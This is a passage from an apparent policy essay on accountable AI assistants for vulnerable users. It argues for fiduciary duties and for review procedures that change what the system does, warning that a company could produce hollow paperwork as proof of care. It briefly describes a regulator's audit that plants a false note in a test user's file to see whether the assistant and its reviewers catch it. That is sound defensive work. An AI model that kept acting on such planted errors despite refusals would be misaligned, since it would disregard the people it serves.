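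Tess could not use a disclosure of conflicts of interest, so her provider should have to remove the conflicts. A ban on commissions and on rewards for time spent would address the provider's interests more directly than any of the six school devices. But a loyal provider could still make mistakes, just as Leo's father, for all his loyalty, may be wrong about whether his son is lonely. A system for people like Tess therefore needs fiduciary duties to help with the company's motives, and direct evidence, revision and review to help with its mistakes.

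### Would it only produce paperwork?

Critics of procedure can find plenty of support in how schools have used individualized education plans. Staff have written plans that nobody read, collected scores that nobody used and held meetings about decisions they had already made. AI could make this worse, because a company could generate a baseline, a notice and a review for every user at almost no cost, then present the documents as proof of care.

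In the experiments on progress monitoring, students' gains were clearer when teachers had to act on the scores than when they only had to collect them. This suggests that procedure helps when it requires people to act on what they measure.

If the same holds for AI, a safeguard should have to change what the system does. Tess's refusal should stop an activity, and a reviewer who finds a mistake should be able to reverse a setting. Regulators could test this by planting errors. For example, they might add a false note to a test user's file saying that she loves loud rooms, then have her refuse one loud room after another. If the assistant kept suggesting loud rooms and the reviewer approved the file, the company's paperwork would be very weak evidence that its safeguards work.
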